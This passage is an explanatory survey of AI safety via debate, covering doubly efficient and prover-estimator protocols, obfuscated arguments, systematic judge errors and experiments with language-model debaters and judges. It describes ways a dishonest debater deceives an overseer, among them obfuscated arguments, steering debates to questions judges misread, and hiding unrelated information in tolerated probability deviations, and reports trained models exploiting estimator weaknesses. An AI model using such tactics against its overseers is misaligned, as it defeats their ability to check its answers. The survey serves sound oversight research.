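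- If the true answer is no, an honest Bob keeps the probability that the judge says yes to at most s, whatever Alice does.

The dishonest debater must lose more often than not, even with unlimited computation against an honest debater who has a time limit. This requirement gives a precise mathematical form to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The debate is doubly efficient only if the honest debater's time is polynomial and the judge's time grows only in proportion to the length of the input and of a single query. The number of queries must also grow more slowly than the input, and ideally not at all.

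The first theorem uses halving again. Alice states what the computation's memory should contain at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on that half until one step is left, and the judge checks it with at most one human judgement. If the final result is false, at least one half contains an error in every round, and Bob can find it by running the computation.

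### Cross-examination

When the memory is large, halving requires the judge to read a lot in every round. The debaters could briefly describe the memory's contents instead, but a dishonest debater can exploit a vague description. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how this happened when people at OpenAI debated physics puzzles in 2019. One puzzle involved an iceberg with an air bubble inside, and a dishonest debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one sentence and the ice plus the air in the next.

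A simpler case is the false claim that there are five primes up to 10. Alice supports it by saying that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob disputes the second count, Alice replies that the two are 5 and 7. If Bob disputes the sum, Alice can say that "between" excludes 5, so she hasn't counted anything twice. Each reply sounds reasonable, but the two replies contradict each other.

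Cross-examination prevents this by letting Bob question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate. The copy does not know which part of the argument Bob will attack. If it includes 5, the two counts overlap and don't support the total. If it excludes 5, only 7 remains and the second count is false. If copies give different answers, Bob can show the contradiction to the judge. To make such a copy of a language model, one only has to remove the later messages from its input. For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggested teams of two, with one partner waiting outside the room.

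A debater who may face such questions must settle every detail of an argument in advance, even if the argument is far too long for the judge to read. In theory, this expands the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the judge read selected parts of a debate, which makes their second protocol simple. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one wrong step, and the judge reads only that step. Nobody has to question a copy of Alice, because the written record already commits her to every detail.

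The main theorems give these bounds:

| Form of debate | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Cross-examination with noisy judgement | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

T is the number of steps, S the size of the memory, and l the length of one question to a person. K measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in human judgement. O(...) means "at most a constant multiple of", so O(1) is a number that does not grow with the computation.

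Two further theorems cover tasks in which Alice must first propose a solution, such as a research plan with an argument for it, and the computation then checks that solution. According to the proofs, these tasks require the same resources as before, not counting the time it takes to find the solution.

### A million steps and one lie

Suppose a company has a million contract clauses on file and wants to know whether fewer than 10,000 of them are unclear. The instructions are to take the clauses in order, decide whether a lawyer would call each one unclear, and keep a running total. Counting each clause as one step, T is a million. In truth exactly 10,000 clauses are unclear, so the correct answer is no. Alice argues for yes, and the debate goes as follows:

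1. Alice writes a record with one line per clause, giving the predicted judgement and the running total. To end at 9,999, Alice enters "clear" for clause 437,201, which any lawyer would call unclear. Every later line correctly adds to the total before it.
2. Bob goes through all the clauses, predicts the judgement on each, and compares the results with Alice's record. Bob then gives the judge the number 437,201.
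3. The judge reads that clause, its line in the record and the line before it, and asks a lawyer whether the clause is unclear. The lawyer says yes. The line is wrong, so Alice loses.

| | Steps worked through | Judgements predicted | Real human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Bob | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Judge | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At one minute per clause, a lawyer would need about eight years of full-time work to judge them all, while the debate takes one minute of the lawyer's time. If Alice had cheated in the addition instead, the judge would not have needed a lawyer. If Alice had been honest and Bob had lied, any line Bob pointed to would have passed the check.

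Halving would take 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The judge would have little to read in each round here, since the memory holds only a running total. If the computation kept notes on every clause, the judge might have to read up to a million notes in each round. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that, with cross-examination, the judge could decide a debate about a computation of a million elementary logical operations by reading 23 bits: 20 to learn which operation Bob disputes and three to check it.

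Bob is essential in this example because random spot checks would almost certainly miss one false line in a million. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They show that one model can be enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the human answers change. For example, if Alice had to falsify 1% of the lines to change the result, 300 random checks would find a false one about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues extend this idea to computations in which later questions depend on earlier answers. They consider robustness a natural requirement because people make mistakes. But they also cite a proof that no single-model method works for every computation that consults an oracle. The count of unclear clauses shows why, since one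 answer decides the result.

### When human judgement is noisy

Real lawyers disagree, and this creates a way to cheat that Irving and colleagues could not rule out in 2018. Suppose that 1,000 of the clauses are borderline, and half of all lawyers would call each one unclear. An honest record would mark about 500 as unclear, but Alice could mark all 1,000 as clear. Bob could not point to a wrong line, because each answer is plausible on its own, even though the chance of lawyers giving all of them is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

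Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by taking the choice of answers away from Alice. Each step now works like this:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. They do this through independent copies, so that neither number can depend on the other.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the record says yes, and otherwise it says no.
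4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute the probability. The judge then asks many people, and Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from the stated probability.

If the two numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, their sum is 1.33 and the result is 0.33. With a stated probability of 0.75, the recorded answer is yes. The result is random as long as one of the numbers is, so the honest debater can prevent the other from steering it. In the caffeine review, Alice might state a 75% probability that a person would find a clear flaw in a study. If Bob disputes this, Alice wins if close to 75% of the raters see the flaw.

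This protocol works only if small errors in the probabilities cannot add up to a large one. In a computation of a million steps, Alice could shift every probability by one in a million. No judge could detect that at any single step, but together the shifts might change the outcome. The theorem requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if no probability of a human answer changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. With K = 2, for example, shifting the probability of every human answer by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by less than two percentage points.

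Every computation meets this condition if K can grow in proportion to T, but then the number of human judgements grows with T², which is more than judging every step would take. The protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a million steps. Ideally, K does not grow with T.

Even then, the constant number of judgements can be large. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect 192d² log 100 answers about the disputed step. For K = 1 this is about 20 million answers, because the judge has to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point in Alice's probability. Asking about each of the million clauses once would take a twentieth as many. Less demanding constants might work in practice, since an opinion poll of 1,000 people is typically accurate to about three points. As written, though, the protocol would save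 human effort only on extremely long computations.

Noise also weakens the guarantee, from the honest debater always winning to winning with a probability of at least 60%. Even at 60%, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

The judge tolerates small deviations in the stated probabilities, so Alice has some freedom even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater could use these deviations to convey information unrelated to the question without losing the debate. In the contract example, Alice might hint at whether a particular supplier is reliable. Each deviation conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose an additional check for deviations that persist over many rounds, which limits the problem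 but is not guaranteed to eliminate it. Their argument is mathematical and does not show that trained models would behave this way.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the theorem on noisy judgement in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Their *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves that the protocol reaches the right verdict with the required probability. It measures time only in oracle queries, defines the Lipschitz condition in a way that makes the theorem slightly stronger, and replaces the debaters' two numbers with an outside source of randomness. Some of its constants also differ from those in the paper, which advises readers to trust the Lean version if in doubt. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The computer check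 rules out errors in the proof but doesn't show that people resemble the oracle.

### Arguments too long to write out

The model defines the right answer as the one that follows from human judgements, so if most lawyers misread a certain kind of clause, an honest debater has to predict the misreading. The model also assumes that debaters can predict human answers very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate still works when the oracle, which represents human judgement, is wrong about some questions or when the debaters have only an approximate version of it.

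The theorems therefore only partly answer the two questions that Leike and colleagues raised in 2018. A judge who sees a single disputed step and hears no speeches is harder for persuasive debaters to manipulate. But the theorems do not show that debate works beyond easily checked facts, because they assume that the computation consists of steps a person can judge.

This assumption also limits what "efficient" means. The honest debater's time is reasonable only relative to T, the length of an argument that people could check in full, given enough time. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving consider the objection that some of an AI's reasoning may have no version that people could check. They reply that human thought and AI are both computations, and that by a widely held thesis one kind of computer can simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown. A version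 that people can judge should therefore exist, but it may be far too long to write out. For example, if it needed the square of the AI's number of steps, a million steps would become a trillion.

For example, a model that has learned from millions of contracts might recognise at once that a clause will lead to a dispute, but justifying this in steps that a lawyer can judge might mean going through much of what the model learned from those contracts. The protocol would require the honest debater to produce that entire justification.

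In Brown-Cohen and Irving's natural remedy, Alice writes a short version of her argument and expands only the steps that Bob disputes, until a person can judge them. But Alice can then use an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can find.

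## Obfuscated arguments and later theory of debate

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which ones. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano add that the argument must be so long that checking steps at random is unlikely to find an error. The opposing debater can then be certain that the argument is wrong but unable to identify a faulty step.

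### An easy question with a hidden flaw

Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. It is the product of two large primes, and a standard test shows within seconds that it is not prime. But the test does not reveal the factors, and no efficient way of finding them is publicly known.

Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Alice doesn't know which, and Bob would have to factor the number to find out. If he challenges a range at random, Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges and the problem repeats.

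A random challenge leads toward the factor one time in ten. Reaching a single number that the judge can test takes about 308 rounds, so Bob's chance of exposing the lie is one in 10³⁰⁸. His odds are poor even for much shorter arguments. If four rounds were enough to reach claims that the judge could check, there would be 10,000 such claims, and Bob would need about 6,900 debates for an even chance of finding the false one at least once. In training, Alice would win 9,999 debates out of 10,000 by lying and all 10,000 by telling the truth, so she would have almost no incentive to be honest. Developers who could run thousands of checks per question would not need a debate because, as Barnes and Christiano point out, they could have the whole argument written out and checked by a model trained to imitate a human checker.

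Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate. Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is known to be hard, so the failure to find a flaw in Alice's ranges means little. Barnes and Christiano worried more about dishonest arguments that look just like honest ones.

### How the problem came to light

Barnes was a research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist, Shane Legg, before she joined OpenAI (AXRP podcast, 2021). At OpenAI, she and Christiano had people debate physics puzzles and changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a new trick. Cross-examination dealt with ambiguous wording, a fixed format made it harder to dodge questions, and a small penalty for choosing the next topic stopped debaters from repeating the same arguments. Even with these changes, dishonest debaters could win with obfuscated arguments, and the researchers constructed one for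 every physics question they were studying.

In their recipe, the debater starts with the answer it has to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support the answer. The debater repeats this many times. If the answer is false, some of the claims will be false too, but the debater never has to find out which ones, and together the claims make the answer easy to defend.

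An honest argument can look the same to a judge as an obfuscated one. Suppose Bob gives a correct argument of 10,000 steps, and Alice replies that it must contain an error but can't say where. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and any step the judge samples will almost certainly be fine. Bob can defend his argument only by convincing the judge that Alice would have found an error if there were one. One honest physics argument already had about 30 claims when the researchers had written out less than half of it. The largest disagreement on any claim at the bottom of the argument was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and people can rarely judge probabilities that precisely.

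Irving and others had warned years earlier that perfect play might be impossible for any real debater. Barnes and Christiano showed that people could deliberately create such situations in ordinary language. They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is short or robust enough that a random search would expose it if it were wrong. In complexity theory terms, cross-examination had seemed to extend debate to NEXP, but they now expected debate with efficient debaters to reach only MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who may also use random numbers.

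This restriction matters most where knowledge comes from experience, as with a model that has learned from millions of contracts. Even given a step-by-step justification, the model might not detect an error, because the steps have so little to do with how it reached its conclusion.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a new set of rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice has to find fault with his probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

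1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
5. The rules compare what these probabilities imply about the original claim with Bob's earlier figure. If the two differ in the direction Alice named, she gains points in proportion to the gap. If they differ in the other direction, she loses points.
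6. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and the debate continues there from step 2.
7. In the last round a person answers the remaining question, and Alice gains or loses according to how far that answer is from Bob's probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small reward at the start. The more probability Bob assigns to her answer, the larger this reward is on average.

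In the example of the 617-digit number, Bob runs the quick test and gives a probability of practically zero that the number is prime. Alice calls this too low and presents her ten ranges. Bob replies that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim is then 90% likely to be true, but all ten cannot be true, which agrees with Bob's first answer. Bob has to say how the claims depend on each other because ten independent claims at 90% would all be true with a probability of 35%, and Alice could have collected points for the inconsistency.

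Now Alice has to bet. Suppose she picks the seventh range, says that 90% is too low, and the debate ends with the truth about that range. If it contains no factor, she gains 0.1 points; if it does, she loses 0.9. She can't tell the ranges apart, so on average she gets

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The flaw is hidden from Alice as well as Bob, so she can't beat his probabilities. Her starting reward is also practically zero, because Bob gave her answer almost no chance of being right. If she had truthfully said that the number is not prime, she would have received nearly the full starting reward.

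If Alice did know where the factor was, she could say that Bob's 90% was too high for that range and collect 0.9 points. The proof rules this out by letting Bob use somewhat more computation than Alice and consult her model. He can then produce probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth.

The rules must also protect an honest Alice from a lying Bob. If Bob's probability for the original claim is far off, she traces the error down through the subclaims. Bob must eventually contradict either himself or the human judge. The stakes rise each round, so what Alice wins at that point outweighs everything she lost earlier.

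The main theorem puts both halves into numbers. Let d be the number of levels of splitting and ρ a measure of how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. An honest Alice who can correctly answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable enough, can expect a payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob. Against a suitable Bob, an Alice who gives the right answer on a share p of questions can expect at most

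p/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that shrinks as Bob gets more computation. Leaving η aside, an Alice who lies half the time earns half as much. With ρ = 4 and four levels, the researchers' estimate implies that training needs on the order of 4⁴ = 256 debates before honesty pays noticeably better. Random challenges to ten subclaims per round would need about 10,000.

The bound on Bob's extra computation grows quickly with q, the number of subclaims per round. It contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing the strategy requires the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice, and training would have to find a similar strategy without those answers.

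### Stability and the arguments it excludes

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in its parts can cause only a limited error in its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related.

The researchers' example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 200 of 300 do. Overturning the majority would take errors in about 50 of those 200. Even if errors always came in batches of exactly that size, the majority would fail only four times as often as each study was wrong, so ρ is 4. With a 1% chance of error per study, the conclusion is wrong at most 4% of the time.

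A mathematical proof of 100 steps, all of them necessary, violates the assumption for any small ρ. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two errors ever occur together, the conclusion is always wrong, which makes ρ equal to 100. A dishonest Bob can exploit this by claiming that exactly one step of a correct proof is false and that he doesn't know which. His probability for each step is 99%, only one percentage point too low, so Alice can gain almost nothing even though she is right. Bob gave the same reply to the lie about the prime number, and the rules cannot distinguish the two cases, so Alice loses her advantage in both.

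Brown-Cohen and Irving stress in their announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, that stability is required for usefulness but not for safety. An honest Bob can counter a false argument whether or not it is stable, but some true answers will go unrewarded because no stable argument for them exists or Alice can't find one. They defend the stability assumption by arguing that people should distrust conclusions that depend precisely on many imprecise judgements. They hope that most unstable arguments are mathematical, in which case debaters could supply computer-checked proofs for those parts and debate the rest. Arguments about contracts may be harder to divide this way. The claim that no two clauses of a 3,000-page draft contradict each other is false if a single pair does, and no proof checker can decide what a clause means to a lawyer.

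The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the conditional probability of one subclaim given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, fixed it by using the separate probability of each subclaim, and joined the paper as authors in its July 2026 revision.

Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 announcement that she admired the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments threaten methods that break problems into parts. She also found the paper's title a little misleading. One reply asked whether she had always expected the problem to affect only true arguments, or whether she thought a proof that Bob's strategy exists was too weak to matter in practice. Both would be reasonable grounds for doubt. Her 2020 post with Christiano was about getting models to reveal everything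 they know, and a method does not achieve this if it rejects a correct but delicate argument.

The protocol's guarantee also holds on average over many questions. It gives debaters a reason to answer truthfully, but it does not let the judge work out who is right in a particular debate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Irving co-wrote, adds the objection that debate and recursive reward modeling may fail because neither has a good way to combine evidence when one piece depends on another. For instance, ten experiments that share a faulty dataset provide little more evidence than one.

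Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the protocol in training. They fine-tuned two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one as prover and one as estimator, on questions about long passages of text. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing, and did not learn to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou conclude that rewards that favour honesty in theory do not necessarily produce it in ordinary training, and that small scale was not the only cause of the failure. The second conclusion is hard to accept on this evidence. Before fine-tuning, their estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability, so the models were probably too weak for a fair test.

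### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set aside obfuscation, which concerns the debaters' work, by assuming all-powerful debaters, and study how much the judge has to read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (0s and 1s) the judge must inspect, across the question and transcript, to be sure of reaching the right verdict whenever one debater plays honestly and well.

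A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can look at no more than 2^k different positions across all possible inputs. If the answer may depend on any of n input bits, then 2^k must be at least n, so the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. For an input of a million bits, the minimum is 20 bits.

The upper limit is close to this. For a computation of s elementary operations, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits. Doubling the computation's length adds one bit to this limit, so going from a million operations to a trillion raises it only from 23 bits to 43.

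The main theorem extends this to everything that debate can decide efficiently. In any such debate, Alice can carry out the judge's procedure on the transcript, and the judge then checks only the step that Bob disputes. The problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited amount of ready-made advice for each input size. Letting the judge choose bits at random does not help here.

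Proving that any natural problem needs much more reading would be very hard. A proof that a problem in NP required log₂ n + 6 bits would imply that computing the answer takes at least 8n operations. After decades of work, the best such bound that the researchers cite for an explicit problem is about 5n.

These results are encouraging but incomplete as a guide to how much human time a debate takes. They measure bits rather than minutes, and 23 bits may lead the judge to a clause that takes an hour to understand. The judge in the model also never misreads anything. The debaters are all-powerful, so Bob can always find the faulty step, which he can't do with an obfuscated argument.

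### One prover instead of two

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published *How to Avoid Debate*, which removes the second debater. A single AI system, the prover, has to convince the judge. Their main method works only for robust computations.

Random spot checks alone are not enough, because later questions can depend on earlier answers. Suppose an AI system reviews a contract and decides what to ask a lawyer about clause 50 after hearing the lawyer's view of clause 10. A dishonest prover could replace an awkward question with a harmless one and report the lawyer's answer to it correctly. To catch this, the judge would have to check that the question was the right one, which depends on the answer about clause 10, which may in turn depend on earlier answers.

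The remedy is to make the prover commit to its answers at the start. For each layer of the computation, it sends the judge a checksum, a short value computed from the full list of questions and answers. It must then prove that everything it later shows the judge matches these checksums, which prevents it from adjusting earlier answers to suit the spot checks.

If changing any fraction ε of the human answers leaves the result the same, the number of answers the judge needs is roughly proportional to 1/ε. For ε = 1%, the judge needs some multiple of 100 answers, whether the computation used ten thousand or ten million. In the version that is secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, the number of answers needed also grows with the number of layers. Another version avoids this growth and needs only a few messages, but it assumes the prover has limited computing power. That assumption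 is awkward when people are supervising an AI system because it is so capable.

Chen and colleagues have another method that needs a single query. It applies when the source of answers is a low-degree polynomial, a formula with a rigid algebraic structure. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody has shown that human judgement can be.

The method needs no second debater, but it cannot handle computations whose result depends on a few answers. It also fails less safely on these than prover-estimator debate, where an honest Alice with an unstable argument may go unrewarded, whereas here a false result can pass the spot checks if developers wrongly believe that the computation is robust. The prover must also carry out the whole computation, as in doubly efficient debate, so the method does not help with arguments that are too long to write out.

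### Judges who repeat the same mistake

All these results assume that a person's answer is correct or, at worst, correct apart from random noise, but people also make systematic errors. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that even trained judges are prone to anchoring, in which an initial figure pulls later estimates towards it, and that exposing a flaw doesn't help if the judge doesn't recognise it as a flaw.

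Irving took up the problem in May 2025 in UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. He then lets Bob declare some human answers unreliable and replace them with whatever he likes, as long as this affects no more than a share ε of all questions. If both debaters are all-powerful, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives every possible set of errors of that size. She would therefore need support from several places, rather than a single clause that lawyers might be misreading.

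Bob has to fix his list of unreliable questions in advance, and the list would be far too long to write down. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Cliff can be asked whether he would reject the human answer to any question, and the judge can test him on random questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff would need to have thought about a great many things beforehand, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

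Whether the assumption holds also depends on which questions one counts. Lawyers might misread only one type of clause in a hundred, but trained debaters could steer nearly every debate to clauses of that type. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer those questions well.

Wei Dai, who had questioned DeepMind's 2018 proposal, asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. He also suggested that the rule gives Bob too much power in a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overrule the answers to all of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without help. Questions about any single contract are a similarly tiny fraction of all legal questions.

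For measurement, the replies suggested comparing ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams who take more time. Another option was to raise ε until the AI system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. This sets the safety margin by how much the system can tolerate while still making progress, and the reply conceded that the method "isn't amazing".

In 2026 Voudouris, Witte and Akata analysed how debaters could exploit such errors, a tactic they call judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris and colleagues showed systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argued that a jury of diverse judges might reduce the risk. As with groups of AI helpers, a jury helps only if its members make different mistakes.

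Even a diverse jury is reliable only on average, and debaters do not pick questions at random. Voudouris and his co-authors therefore argue that what matters is how judges perform on the worst claims a dishonest debater could lead them to. If every member of the jury gets one kind of claim wrong, a debater who can steer the argument to it wins every time.

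## Experiments in which models debate without being trained for it

The theorems about debate describe ideal debaters. Researchers can test whether debates between existing models help a judge by instructing two models to argue and counting how often the judge picks the right answer. This takes much less compute than training debaters, but it cannot show what debaters would learn to do if they were rewarded for winning.

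### Imitating the capability gap

Debate is meant for supervising AI systems that know and understand more than their judges. When these experiments began, no such system existed for most tasks, and researchers also needed questions with known answers to check the judge's verdicts. They have therefore simulated the gap between debaters and judges in two ways.

One way to give the debaters an advantage over the judge is to hide information. The debaters read a story, and the judge answers a question about it without seeing it, depending on the debaters for facts. This gap is easy to control because giving the judge the story removes it. But the judge lacks only facts, whereas a person supervising a very capable system might have an entire contract and still not understand why a clause is dangerous. These experiments also usually include software that marks whether a quotation appears in the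 story, and real supervisors may have no such tool.

The other way is to hide nothing from the judge but use a weaker model in that role. This captures differences in skill and reasoning, but debate adds little if the judge is too weak to follow the arguments or already knows the answer. A small model's weaknesses may also differ from a person's.

Neither method tests arguments by a superhuman debater. The debaters are also usually commercial models that developers have trained to be honest, which may make them unusually poor at defending false answers.

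### Stories the judge cannot see

Julian Michael recalls in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that he and his colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories hidden from the judges. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer and the judge may ask questions. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer helped the judges.

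Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. The debaters read science fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for three rounds over two possible answers. For each argument, the model wrote 16 versions, and the one rated most persuasive went to the judge. These were the judges' accuracies:

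| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | At least 89% (estimate) |

More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

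Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so always believing the consultant gives a judge 50% accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that such baselines may also encourage automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's advice. A more informative test compares debate with a judge who has no help and with one who can read the full story.

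### Google DeepMind's test on nine tasks

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison from one reading task to nine tasks, each with 128 questions that had two possible answers. On three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see: a story, a Wikipedia article or an expert's explanation of a science problem. On five, nobody had extra information, and the questions covered college subjects, common misconceptions, logic, school mathematics and advanced science. The ninth task combined text with images.

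Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models, namely Gemini Pro 1.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's small open model Gemma 7B. The researchers compared six conditions:

- Direct answering: the judge sees only the question and the two answers.
- Direct answering with the article: the judge also reads the hidden text.
- Consultancy: one model argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.
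- Debate: two models argue for opposite answers, normally for three rounds.
- Open consultancy: the consultant argues for the answer it would choose itself.
- Open debate: one debater argues for the answer it would choose, and the other must oppose it.

Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. Its results against direct answering without the article depended on the judge:

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Text-only tasks with nothing hidden |
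|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

The two middle rows are the most relevant to oversight, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use the debates, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself and so was as capable as the debaters. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

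In October 2024 Shah and colleagues drew three conclusions from these experiments. First, judges who couldn't see the text did significantly worse with a debate than judges who could read it, although theory suggests that debate should nearly match or even surpass full access. Second, when nothing was hidden from them, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. Third, the experiments gave only limited evidence that stronger debaters make judges much more accurate, an effect the researchers considered essential for debate to succeed in the long run.

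The third conclusion came from a tournament of 512 pairings among five debaters, the weakest of which was Gemma 7B. All five were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. On the hidden-text tasks, higher-rated debaters also led to more accurate verdicts. On the other tasks, the debaters differed little in persuasiveness or in their effect on accuracy. Khan and colleagues had found a stronger trend, but on a single dataset.

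Several changes that should have helped made little difference. Neither holding three rounds of debate instead of one nor choosing the most persuasive of four arguments significantly affected accuracy. Kenton and colleagues considered both results mildly discouraging for training models to debate, since choosing the best of several arguments roughly approximates training, and extra rounds should let debaters rebut each other. Letting the judge reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference or reduced accuracy, perhaps because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better arguments in the transcript.

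### When the model picks its own side

The open conditions are closer to actual use, where a model gives the answer it prefers and the overseer has to notice when that answer is wrong. For these conditions, Kenton and colleagues reused the existing conversations in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice. The model's choice was correct on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

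In open consultancy, the consultant convinced the judge about equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge was somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the first debater was right, but much more accurate when the first debater was wrong.

Overall accuracy does not show this advantage. On the text questions where nothing was hidden, a judge who approved every answer would be right 84% of the time without catching any mistakes. On the hidden-text tasks, open consultancy led to higher overall accuracy than open debate. But as a training signal, it would tend to reinforce whatever answers the consultant chose, including wrong ones.

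### Whether the judges were to blame

Shah and colleagues blamed the judges, since the debaters' arguments seemed quite good. Kenton and colleagues suggested that models have little practice weighing two opposing arguments, because developers train and test them mostly on answering questions directly.

The researchers also read 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest judge, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. Of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, six had ambiguous questions, and the dishonest debater had picked a reading that suited its answer. In two others the honest debater argued badly, one required outside facts, and the judge was at fault in the remaining three. The judge was therefore at fault in 14 of the 24 debates, and a better judge would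 not have made the six ambiguous questions clear.

The experiment by Khan and colleagues supports the diagnosis less than one might expect. People judged more accurately than the model both with debate and without any help, but debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for people and the model alike. Their gains may differ when the judge has to follow a difficult argument and not just weigh quotations from a story.

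*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a small experiment, combined the two ways of imitating the gap. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about fictional countries that they had read about and the judge had not. The dishonest side won 1.9% of 318 debates when the judge was another copy of the same model, and 18.6% when the judge was a model with 8 billion parameters. Judging ability therefore matters even when both judges lack the same facts. But the dishonest side's low win rates may partly reflect how the questions were written, since in the published example the correct answer cites specific figures and the wrong one doesn't.

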